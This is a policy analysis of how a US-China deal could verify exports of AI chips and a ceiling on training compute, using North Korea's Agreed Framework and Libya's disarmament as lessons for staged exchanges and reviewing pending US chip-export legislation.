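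The larger problem is that location data is less useful once chips are allowed into China. Catching smugglers only requires knowing whether a chip is in China, but enforcing the H200 terms requires knowing which building it is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, and early versions were accurate only to a few hundred miles. Even with 20-mile accuracy, a regulator could not tell an internet company's data centre from a military one across the same city.

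The chip also has to be switched on and connected to respond to a challenge. The roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong wouldn't respond, and neither would chips stolen on the way to a data centre.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can identify the building that is supposed to hold the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors collect the licence, the floor plan and a list of serial numbers before a visit, then compare a random sample of chips with the list. Inspectors should also check that the equipment runs. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the men deceived inspectors with non-working replica servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a law firm.

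A live video tour costs less. The inspector tells staff where to take the camera and asks them to do something unpredictable, such as hold up a code, to make it harder to substitute a recording or AI-generated video.

Another option is to ask the owner to deliver particular chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. In Singapore or Malaysia, that deadline would make it difficult to retrieve a chip from China in time. Inside China, a military laboratory could return a borrowed chip the same day, so the test would show much less.

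All of these checks work better with a registry of serial numbers and owners, from which inspectors can draw chips at random. The number they need to check depends on the share that the owner has diverted:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share diverted)^(number checked)

If the owner has diverted 2 percent of a large shipment, the chance that 150 random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent. The size of the shipment hardly matters, so the same 150 checks would be enough for 100,000 chips or a million.

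| Share diverted | Chance that 150 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

Small diversions are much harder to find, but they can still matter in a large shipment. Diverting 0.1% of a million H200s would yield 1,000 chips, more than the roughly 760 that BIS now counts as "significant" computing in an overseas data centre.

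The formula assumes that the registry is complete and that inspectors detect every fake. If they accepted half of the fakes, the chance of catching a 2 percent diversion with 150 checks would drop from 95 to 78 percent.

Inspectors would also find chips missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a sample of 150 has a 49 percent chance of including at least one chip replaced in the past year, so one missing chip wouldn't prove cheating. Owners would have to report replacements as they happened and keep the broken chips for inspection.

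### Checking users and workloads

The established way to check a user is to investigate the buyer before the sale. Exporters screen the company, its owners and its directors against US blacklists, and look for warning signs such as an order much larger than the business seems to need. BIS also bars them from deliberately staying ignorant of inconvenient facts, for example by telling sales staff not to discuss what the chips are for. Outside auditors could confirm that exporters had met these standards.

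These checks can stop a careless front company, but they are weaker against a real internet company that buys chips for its own customers and later lets a military institute use them.

Checking what the chips do is harder still. An auditor can ask whether a buyer's business fits its declared use, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low. They expect more from auditing a cloud company's usage logs and bills, from which an auditor can estimate how much computing each customer has used:

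total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of use

A customer that rented 1,000 H200s for 90 days and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed would have used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek needed to train V3. The auditor would still not know whether the customer had trained a model or answered queries. A customer could also split its work among several cloud companies, so those companies would have to share records.

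To verify a limit on training, inspectors would need a record of the jobs that chips run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a data centre logs what its chips do, inspectors confirm that the log is true, and the data centre then shows that the logged jobs left too little chip time for a forbidden training run. A secure processor beside each chip could support the log by saving occasional snapshots of the chip's memory. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job and check that the result matches.

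The lower the limit on training runs, the more of its chips' time a data centre's operator has to account for. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At full speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million of them, or 13 percent. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for at least 87 percent of its chips' time. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for nearly 99 percent, which leaves very little room for lost records or secret work unrelated to training.

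China might have good reasons to keep some of its computing jobs secret. Repeating a job could also expose a company's code and data unless inspectors used computers that both governments trusted, and no such facility exists.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence could penalise a breach, which the other methods can only detect. The chip would need a new signed code after a set time or amount of use. The issuer could send the code as a file, so the chip wouldn't have to be online. If inspectors found a violation, the issuer would withhold the next code, and the chip would slow down or stop.

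Chips that depend on a renewable licence would change the bargain considerably, since Washington can't otherwise take back chips it has sold. With a 90-day licence, it could end most of their benefit within three months of a breach by refusing renewal. But the licence would have to withstand attack by a state that can study the chip in its own laboratories, and a state that broke the protection could use the chips indefinitely.

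Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes using such features to encourage safer designs. A chip that could report its location, or lose performance if moved or used for a forbidden purpose, would face looser controls than an ordinary one. In many less trusted countries, a company could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence if the chips met a new security standard, but only 200 if they didn't. The proposal would have amended an exception in the now rescinded AI Diffusion Rule.

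Burga estimates that chipmakers could provide location checks soon after the rule took effect. He would give chipmakers ten months before chips could qualify by limiting their own performance. Some of the features might need years of research to be secure.

He would not use conditional controls to sell chips to China, because a determined state might get around any of the features. This is a serious objection to a deal that depends on those features, but less so if they support inspections, because China would then have to defeat the chip's security and fool the inspectors too. The number of chips also matters, since Washington might accept the risk for 50,000 H200s but not for a million.

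### Terms of sale and a national ceiling

Suppose that every method worked perfectly on every chip sold under a deal. Washington could then enforce the terms of sale, because those terms apply only to chips that it has counted and can find again. It still couldn't verify a limit on China's total compute or its largest training run. The share of China's computing under observation would be:

coverage = monitored imports ÷ all compute available to China

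The denominator includes chips that China makes, smuggles in, rents abroad or bought before the deal. ChinaTalk estimates that China already owns or rents about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If nobody monitored these, coverage would depend on new sales as follows.

| Monitored imports | Unmonitored compute | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 2.8 million | 8% |
| 1 million | 2.8 million | 26% |
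| 1 million, after another year of Huawei production at its 2026 rate | 3.7 million | 21% |
| 11.2 million | 2.8 million | 80% |

The United States can't bring most of China's compute under monitoring just by selling it monitored chips. To reach 80 percent coverage, it would have to sell enough chips to multiply China's total compute by five, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. With any smaller sale, the monitored share falls each year as Chinese factories add unmonitored chips.

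Even with high coverage, the unmonitored chips could be enough for a forbidden run. The unmonitored 2.8 million is more than 200 times the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. A Chinese developer could obey every condition on its imported chips and use others for the forbidden run. The imported chips would even help by serving customers, which would free Huawei or smuggled chips for training.

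Washington can increase the monitored share of China's computing power without selling China more chips. Rented computing is the easiest part to monitor, since the data centres are outside China and their operators now need a US licence to provide much of it to Chinese companies. BIS could make usage records a condition of the licence. Better location checks in third countries would also reduce smuggling. Neither step would affect chips that China makes for itself.

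### What a national ceiling would need

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing a limit into three tasks. Inspectors must watch known chips, track every new chip into a monitored building, and find any existing chips a country has hidden. Conditions on imports cover only the first two tasks, and only for American chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first task to be technically manageable once inspectors are inside the data centres. Cameras, power meters and network monitors can supplement one another, and if inspectors still have doubts, the operator can switch the chips off. China would have to declare its data centres and admit inspectors to all of them, including those that use only Huawei chips.

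Proponents of chip tracking think it is feasible because so few companies supply the industry, but the suppliers they name are TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. To track Chinese chips, inspectors would also need access to SMIC's factories, Chinese memory plants, and the sites that join processors and memory. Under the strictest version of the scheme, any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop production. Beijing would be reluctant to show a rival government how well its chip factories work, especially as it keeps their yields secret.

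Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Epoch AI used mainly public records and satellite images to locate the data centres that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Epoch searched only for large sites, and governments with intelligence agencies should do better.

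Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need a site just above that size. If the developer took a year, it would need only about 3,200 chips running at full speed and could divide them among several buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a violation.

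Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear capabilities. A compute agreement would similarly need interviews with engineers, protection for whistleblowers, and the right to visit suspicious sites that China hadn't declared.

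A less demanding deal could restrict only what China does with imported chips, and monitoring those chips would be enough to check compliance. If a deal limited all Chinese computing but checked only Nvidia chips, the US would largely have to trust China to comply.

### The backdoor objection

China has already objected to much weaker monitoring than this. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced it would get H20 licences, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

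The lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The original text published by the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it also lets the department choose among methods that include location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that owners will have time to move the evidence unless inspections are random or at very short notice.

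The bill, which Congress may attach to the annual defence act, is meant to detect chips that reach China illegally. It wouldn't monitor compliance with a compute limit. In the passages Rehman quotes, it requires a way to tell whether someone has diverted a chip, but not a way to switch the chip off.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they shouldn't have kill switches either, because a hidden control is a permanent weakness that criminals or hostile governments could learn to use. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 designed to let the government read messages, which turned out to have security flaws. Reber did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

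Nvidia's position on tracking has softened since then. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately the company could meet the requirements. Later that month Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its own tool, which it says can't disable a chip.

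The summons may have been partly a pretext, since it suited Beijing's effort to discourage purchases of the H20, but the underlying worry is reasonable. A chip that sends data to an American company could reveal how much computing a Chinese laboratory has and when that computing is in use, and one that needs an American code to run could stop working in a crisis over Taiwan. Tang and Tran expect tighter monitoring to push China further towards its own chips. If so, each condition that makes relief safer for Washington also makes it less valuable to Beijing.

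Several designs could reduce the conflict. The simplest is to leave the chip unmodified and rely on visits, cameras and serial numbers, which would need no new technology but would require more access. A location check that measures only signal delay would reveal the chip's approximate location and nothing about what it is computing, although Beijing would have to believe that the software did nothing else.

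Devices outside the chip may be easier for both governments to accept. Engineers from each country could take apart a power meter or network monitor before installing it, and the same device might work on Huawei's chips, which American software can't monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests giving groups of 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would carry answers to customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but wouldn't have to see any code. Reinforcement learning could still partly get around this restriction, since sites that generate practice answers mostly send text.

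The paper also describes a secure processor that could be added to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. It would check a chip's work without revealing the details to inspectors. Some versions would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with them. Beijing might find those versions no more acceptable than a kill switch.

Expiring licences are the hardest to reconcile with China's objection, because they are useful to Washington only if it can refuse to renew them. A joint body could issue the renewal codes under rules agreed in advance, so that neither government alone could disable a chip. This would make China safer from a sudden American cut-off, but it would also let China block the penalty for its own breach. A deal that limited both countries would be a better safeguard, because American data centres would have to use the same devices, which would give Washington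 its own reason to keep hidden controls out of them.

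## Ordering the steps: lessons from North Korea and Libya

Whichever government moves first can be cheated. Washington could withhold the promised chips after China opens its data centres to inspectors, or China could send the inspectors home after Washington ships a million H200s. Negotiators therefore often split the concessions into smaller ones and exchange them in pairs, which diplomats call action-for-action.

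If each side has to give up something worth 100, the first mover in a single exchange risks losing 100. In ten exchanges of 10, it risks only 10 at a time. A government that could cheat has reason not to as long as:

gain from cheating now < chance of being caught × value of the remaining steps

If a government would gain 10 units by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheating, the remaining steps must be worth more than 20 units to that government to deter it. At the last step it has nothing left to lose, and a partner who expects it to cheat then may cheat one step earlier. Making the deal renewable, with no agreed last step, helps prevent this. Saving the biggest reward for the end is risky because the government that owes it then has the most to gain by withholding it.

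The United States traded in steps with North Korea from 1994 and with Libya from 2003.

### The Agreed Framework

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it blocked inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It had a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium well suited to bombs, and it was building two larger ones. In October 1994 it agreed to give them up in exchange for two light-water reactors, a type of power reactor that is harder to use for weapons. Until the first was ready, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil to replace the lost energy. The text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), puts the steps in this order:

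| When | North Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactors and related plants, with IAEA monitoring | Has already given written assurances |
| Within three months | Eases barriers to trade | Eases barriers to trade and starts oil deliveries, which rise to 500,000 tons a year |
| After about six months | Lets routine inspections resume at sites outside the freeze | Concludes a supply contract for the new reactors |
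| When much of the reactor project is complete | Satisfies the IAEA about all its nuclear material | Then delivers the key nuclear components |
| On completion, with a target of 2003 | Finishes dismantling the old reactors | Finishes the new ones |

The order protected both sides on the largest items. North Korea could wait to disclose its past nuclear activities until most of a power station was built, and the United States could withhold the nuclear parts until inspectors were satisfied. The drawback was that nobody would soon find out how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the deal postponed special inspections and dismantlement for at least five years.

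North Korea had only a US promise for the rest. *The U.S./North Korean Agreement*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, called the Framework a political agreement that was not legally binding. In *Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil, but a president cannot appropriate money.

### Late oil and later reactors

Less than three weeks after the signing, the Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them disliked the agreement. Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress in 1995 that he expected it to cost the United States $20 million to $30 million a year. The oil alone cost about $65 million in each of the first two full years.

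The administration had counted on other countries to pay the difference. According to testimony in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), 22 countries and the European Union had given $52 million for oil by July 1998, while the United States had given about $120 million. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that bought the oil and was to build the reactors, had started the year $47 million in debt. Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the hearing, complained that Congress had approved everything the administration asked for, so either the administration had asked for too little or other countries had failed to pay.

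The oil came late as a result. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that KEDO finished the 1997 deliveries about three months after the October deadline and the 1998 deliveries about four months after. No oil arrived in some months, but in October 1996 more than a fifth of a year's supply arrived, at ports with little storage. North Korea wanted a fixed timetable. In February 1999 KEDO gave it a provisional one but warned that the dates depended on foreign legislatures.

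The reactors were much further behind. The supply contract took 14 months instead of six, and KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, a year before both reactors were supposed to be finished. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, told the Senate that his team had recommended conventional power stations, which KEDO could have provided much sooner. North Korea insisted on nuclear ones, which put the most valuable reward, and the inspections that depended on it, almost a decade away.

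North Korea responded to the delays in 1998 by starting maintenance work at its frozen plutonium separation plant and warning of "unpredictably serious" consequences, but it didn't restart the plant. This was a fairly mild case of action-for-action in reverse, with one side answering the other's delays by backing away from its own commitments.

### The enrichment dispute and the collapse

According to Brookings (2006), North Korea admitted to an American envoy in October 2002 that it had a programme to make highly enriched uranium, a bomb material that can be produced without a reactor. North Korea later denied having said so. KEDO's board suspended the oil shipments in November and cut the reactor work to a minimum. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and began reactivating its plutonium facilities, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It tested a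 nuclear device in October 2006. KEDO gave up the project the same year without finishing either reactor.

In the American account, North Korea broke the deal by cheating. The Korea Economic Institute calls the enrichment programme a "major, direct violation". The freeze covered only the graphite reactors and related facilities, but North Korea also agreed in the text to carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment.

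North Korea says the United States broke the Agreed Framework first. The reactors were years late, oil deliveries were irregular, and the United States kept most of its economic sanctions until 2000. North Korea also maintained that it never got the promised assurance against American nuclear attack. In January 2002, President Bush named it part of an "axis of evil".

Both lists of complaints are largely accurate, but North Korea's breach was more serious. Washington's failures were in the open, and by 1999 it had partly made up for the late oil, whereas North Korea hid a second way of making the weapon it had promised not to build. North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant in 2010, so it certainly had a programme by then, although American intelligence officials had become less sure how far the programme had got in 2002.

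The freeze still achieved a lot. By Gallucci's estimate, the small reactor had produced about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, so eight years of freeze prevented roughly eight bombs. North Korea also never finished the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for 25 to 30 bombs a year. But its spent fuel already held about six bombs' worth. American technicians sealed that fuel in canisters and left it in North Korea, which reprocessed it after the deal collapsed.

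Stopping the oil punished North Korea for its enrichment programme, but it also removed the country's reason to keep its plutonium frozen, and plutonium was the quicker route to a bomb. A smaller penalty might have preserved the freeze while the two sides argued about uranium, but it might also have taught North Korea that it could cheat without serious consequences. The agreement had no terms on what either side could do after a breach.

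### Libya gives up its programme

Libyan officials approached Britain in March 2003 with an offer to give up their weapons programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya*. That October, around the time of the first American and British visits to Libyan sites, Italy intercepted a shipment of uranium-enrichment centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

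In the House Committee on International Relations' *Disarmament of Libya's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), Paula DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification, said that Washington didn't upgrade diplomatic ties until her verifiers had confirmed that a phase was complete.

| Phase | What Libya did | What the United States did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Began January 2004 | Gave up weapon designs, uranium compounds and key centrifuges | Lifted travel restrictions and let firms with old Libyan holdings negotiate their return |
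| Began February 2004 | Gave up over 1,000 tons of nuclear and missile equipment and destroyed over 3,000 chemical munitions | Permitted most trade and investment and opened a liaison office |
| Ended September 2004 | Provided documents, interviews and access to sites | Ended most remaining economic sanctions and released over $1 billion in frozen assets |

Libya stayed on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006, when Washington removed it and restored full diplomatic relations.

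The most dangerous items left Libya first. The Department of Energy (2004) put the January shipment at less than 5 percent of the eventual total by weight, but it included what the department called the central ingredients of a nuclear weapons capability. This order suited the United States well, but it meant that Libya had given up its best leverage before it received anything substantial.

The IAEA took longer to finish. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (September 2008) reported that the issues the agency had raised were no longer outstanding. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but never received their rotating parts, and inspectors found no sign of work on an actual weapon. Libya had given them prompt access to people and places beyond what its agreements required. Even so, on several points the agency could say only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent"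 with the evidence, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it.

### What Libya thought it was owed

DeSutter told Congress that the United States had made no promises and given no security assurances. However, *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain*, a 2007 article in Arms Control Today, reported that Libya's ambassador in Washington said Libya would not be a model for other countries because "many promises were not met". The article found no public American or British promise beyond better relations, but it listed what looked like specific commitments made along the way. For example, the United States announced cooperation on nuclear medicine in 2005, but two years later this amounted to some training, literature and eight visits by experts.

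Libya had also left commitments unfulfilled. It hadn't sold the roughly 1,000 tons of uranium ore concentrate it had agreed to sell, it had cancelled a contract for destroying its chemical agents, and nobody had carried out the agreed yearly counts of its remaining Scud missiles.

In November 2009 Libya used the little leverage it had left by stopping a plane from taking its last highly enriched uranium to Russia. Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif told the American ambassador that the regime was "fed up", according to U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment From U.S* (2009). He listed the "compensation" he thought Libya was due, including military equipment, a nuclear medicine centre and help with the cost of destroying chemical weapons. The ambassador replied that Libyan bureaucracy had caused many of the delays. But Saif's actual request was for a message to his father reaffirming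 the relationship. The uranium left in December.

Neither Libya nor the United States could show that the other had broken its word, because nobody had written down how much Libya would get or when. Sanctions relief had been worth a lot, but Libya's representatives still talked as if it had received nothing. Its ambassador to the United Nations used the word "nothing" in UPI's *Libya losing patience with United States* (2009), and he thought North Korea and Iran had noticed.

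### After Gaddafi's fall

In March 2011 the United States, Britain and France began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him in October. Britain's 2006 security agreement with Libya promised help only against an attack with chemical or biological weapons.

Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea, which replied angrily and threatened to reconsider a planned summit with Trump. Iran's supreme leader also cited Gaddafi as a warning in 2011. Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, in a deal that the United States left three years later.

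Libya's example probably made disarmament harder to sell to governments that feared being overthrown. It is much less clear that Libya's nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi, since so little of it worked. The lesson also applies less to China, which has a nuclear arsenal and would keep it under a compute deal.

Libya had also breached its commitments. After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities reported chemical weapons that his government had never declared (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Inspectors had missed this part of the programme even though it was fairly small and they had unusually good access.

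### How a chip deal differs

Fuel oil is used up when it is burned, so when KEDO stopped deliveries, North Korea had only what was left in its tanks. The most the United States could lose at any time was a few recent shipments. But an H200 chip delivered in the first month of a deal would still work in the thirtieth, so the possible US loss would grow with every delivery.

Small diversions also matter more with chips than with oil. KEDO put flow meters on the oil at seven power and heating plants, but power cuts disabled some of the meters and nobody monitored the oil in storage. State Department officials told GAO that perhaps 5 percent had gone to unauthorized uses, a loss Washington could tolerate. Five percent of 250,000 H200s would be 12,500 chips, almost enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP.

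Libya took the greater risk in its deal. It sent its equipment to Tennessee and couldn't get it back, while the United States could have reimposed sanctions. In a chip deal, the United States would take the greater risk, because it would hand over goods that China could keep, and China could abandon its compute limits at any time. Information is one of the few lasting things China could give. Once it told the United States where its data centres are and how many chips they hold, it couldn't make that information secret again, though it could move the chips.

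Libya's disarmament could also be completed, because its programme depended on foreign suppliers, had never enriched any uranium and could be shipped out of the country. China's chip industry is large, commercial and still growing, and nobody expects Beijing to surrender it. Inspectors would have to keep checking a compute limit for as long as it lasted. They would also have to check sites China hadn't declared, since North Korea's freeze held at the sites inspectors were watching while enrichment work went on elsewhere.

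A chip deal would remove one American weakness, because Chinese companies would pay for the chips instead of Congress. But Washington would still depend on others to deliver them. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026 even though it had licences to sell them, so a deal should specify whether the United States owes China licences or delivered chips.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below applies these lessons to a deal that limits training runs in both countries. The quantities are invented, but they are small enough for the United States to risk and large enough to give China a reason to continue.

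| Step | Trigger | What each side does | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations, months 1–3 | Signature | Both list every data centre above 10,000 H100-equivalents; Washington licenses some rented computing for Chinese companies | Satellite images, power use and sales records |
| 2. Trial visits, months 4–6 | Neither side finds a large gap in the other's list | Each opens five sites that the other chooses; Washington extends the rental licences | Serial numbers, power meters and reruns of a few declared jobs |
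| 3. First monitored batch, months 7–12 | The sites match the lists | Washington licenses 50,000 H200s for named buildings | 150 random chip checks a quarter |
| 4. Training limit, months 13–18 | Two quarters without a serious breach | Both stop runs above 10^26 FLOP; Washington licenses 250,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory a quarter | Records of chip time at all declared sites |
| 5. Larger quotas, months 19–30 | Two more such quarters | The limit continues; Washington adds 50,000 H200s a quarter to the memory | The same, plus short-notice visits to undeclared sites |
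| 6. Renewal, yearly from month 31 | A year without a serious breach | Both reset the ceiling and the quotas together | The same |

Each step also needs an agreed response to a breach. The last two columns list what each side would lose if it did its part and the other then quit the deal.

| Step | Response to a breach | American loss if China defects | Chinese loss if the United States defects |
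|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days to correct the list, then no rented computing | Three months of rented computing, and secrecy about its own sites | Secrecy about its largest data centres |
| 2 | A repeat visit, then suspended rental licences | Six months of rented computing | Details of five sites, some using only Huawei chips |
| 3 | The next batch shrinks by ten chips for each one missing | 50,000 H200s | The later deliveries; it keeps the chips |
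| 4 | No more memory; after a forbidden run, the other side may resume its own in 60 days | Memory for up to 63,000 H100-equivalents, and six months without its largest runs | Six months without its largest runs, and a halt in memory supplies |
| 5 | Smaller deliveries for missing chips, none after a forbidden run | Up to 82,000 H100-equivalents more each quarter | Up to 18 months without its largest runs |
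| 6 | As in step 5 | Everything delivered so far | The coming year's supply |

By the end of month 30, China would have received 250,000 H200s and enough memory for up to 189,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. Together that is about 16 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it has now. No quarter would add more than 3 percent, so Washington could stop at any point without losing much in the latest exchange.

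The H200s are a weak incentive, because Beijing has left about 600,000 of them in storage in Hong Kong. Step 3 includes them mainly to test the inspections on a batch whose loss would do little harm to either side. The memory, which Beijing has asked for, arrives only when the training limit takes effect, and in quarterly amounts to limit stockpiling.

Separate penalties for missing chips and forbidden runs are meant to avoid the choice Washington faced over North Korea in 2002. If 40 chips disappeared, the next batch would shrink by 400 and the training limit would stay in force. Owners whose chips had failed could avoid the penalty by handing them over.

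The schedule shares a weakness with the Agreed Framework, which is that visits to undeclared sites come late. China could run a secret data centre for a year and a half before inspectors had the right to look for it on the ground. By then Washington would have supplied at most 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of China's present compute. Moving those visits to step 2 would be safer for the United States, but China would almost certainly refuse to open suspected military sites in return for a few months of rented chips.

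The ceiling would also leave many leading models unrestricted, but exceeding it in 90 days would require a site large enough to be on the declared list. A ceiling of 10^25 would restrict more models, but a developer could reach it in 90 days with 1,300 chips, so both governments would have to declare and inspect far more buildings to verify the limit.

Thirteen months is a long wait for that limit. If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP on the day the limit takes effect would match one of more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP on the day of signature. The two governments could start the limit six months earlier, with the first batch of chips, but they would not yet know whether the inspections worked.

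## Whether a US promise of relief would last

If the two governments signed the illustrative deal in January 2027, a new American president would take office in month 25, when half of the larger quotas would still be undelivered. China would have to believe that a president who hadn't signed the deal would keep issuing the licences. It would also have to consider Congress, which has spent much of 2026 trying to take control of chip policy from the president.

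### Who can grant relief and take it away

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has delegated much of its authority over exports to the president, mainly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS exercises it. BIS doesn't have to ask for public comment before it changes a rule, and its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres took effect three days after BIS announced it. BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice.

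A president could therefore approve more exports of H200s or memory to China within days, a successor could stop them just as fast, and neither would need a vote in Congress.

Congress can take the decision back by passing a law. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, a legal analysis for Lawfare, notes that Congress did this in the defence act for 1999. Worried about technology reaching China, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department. A president can't relax such a restriction unless the law allows it.

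The table counts each time since April 2025 that Washington tightened or eased a control.

| Control | Tightened | Eased | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 chip | April 2025 | July 2025 | 2 |
| Chip-design software | May 2025 | July 2025 | 2 |
| Entity List expansion | September 2025 | November 2025 | 2 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Before the period | May 2025 | 1 |
| H200 chip | Before the period | December 2025 | 1 |
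| Computing rented abroad | November 2026 | – | 1 |

That makes nine changes in 20 months, and in three of them the administration undid its own restriction. A Chinese negotiator could conclude that neither American restrictions nor American permissions last. Trump has not so far withdrawn permission to sell a chip after granting it, but Congress may.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. It applies to exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and divides data-centre chips into two groups.

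Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for the first group, "restricted" chips. These include any chip with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000. They also include any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that scores 4,800 or more, so Nvidia couldn't sell China a new chip that scores 20,000. The bill has no emergency waiver.

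The second group, "covered" chips, takes in existing products that score at least 4,800, and chips with memory faster than about 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies on both counts. The H20 scores only 2,368, but its memory is nearly three times as fast as the threshold. BIS could still license these chips, but only 30 days after sending Congress the application and certifying that:

- the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities and never will, with enforceable means of making sure;
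- the sale won't harm the American defence industry or leave American buyers short of chips;
- it won't harm the American lead over China in total installed processing power;
- it won't harm national security.

The certification about the buyer would be very hard to make. The Defense Department calls Tencent, one of the first companies to receive H200s, a "Chinese Military Company". A compute deal could help with the certification about installed processing power. Almost any sale would narrow the American lead a little, but if China had accepted a verified ceiling on its total compute, officials would have a much better argument that the lead was safe.

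The bill would also affect high-bandwidth memory, because it covers everything under entry 3A090, where BIS lists both that memory and AI chips. Read literally, the bill would require these certifications for the memory Beijing has asked for, but wouldn't ban that memory.

Existing licences for covered chips would end on the day the bill became law. BIS would then have to reject new applications within one business day. This freeze would last until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The April text sets no deadline for it, so the administration could shorten the freeze by writing the strategy quickly. BIS couldn't change the thresholds for two years after that.

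The bill has changed on its way through Congress. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) summarises the version added in July to the Senate's defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

| | House committee, January 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Defence bill, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Banned | Banned | Banned for 18 months |
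| H200-class chips | Licence after 30 days' notice | Licence after 30 days' notice and certifications | Licence after certifications |
| Power to block a licence | Joint resolution within the 30 days | No special procedure | 30-day window, according to a December report |
| Existing licences | Ended | Ended | Not in the sponsor's summary |

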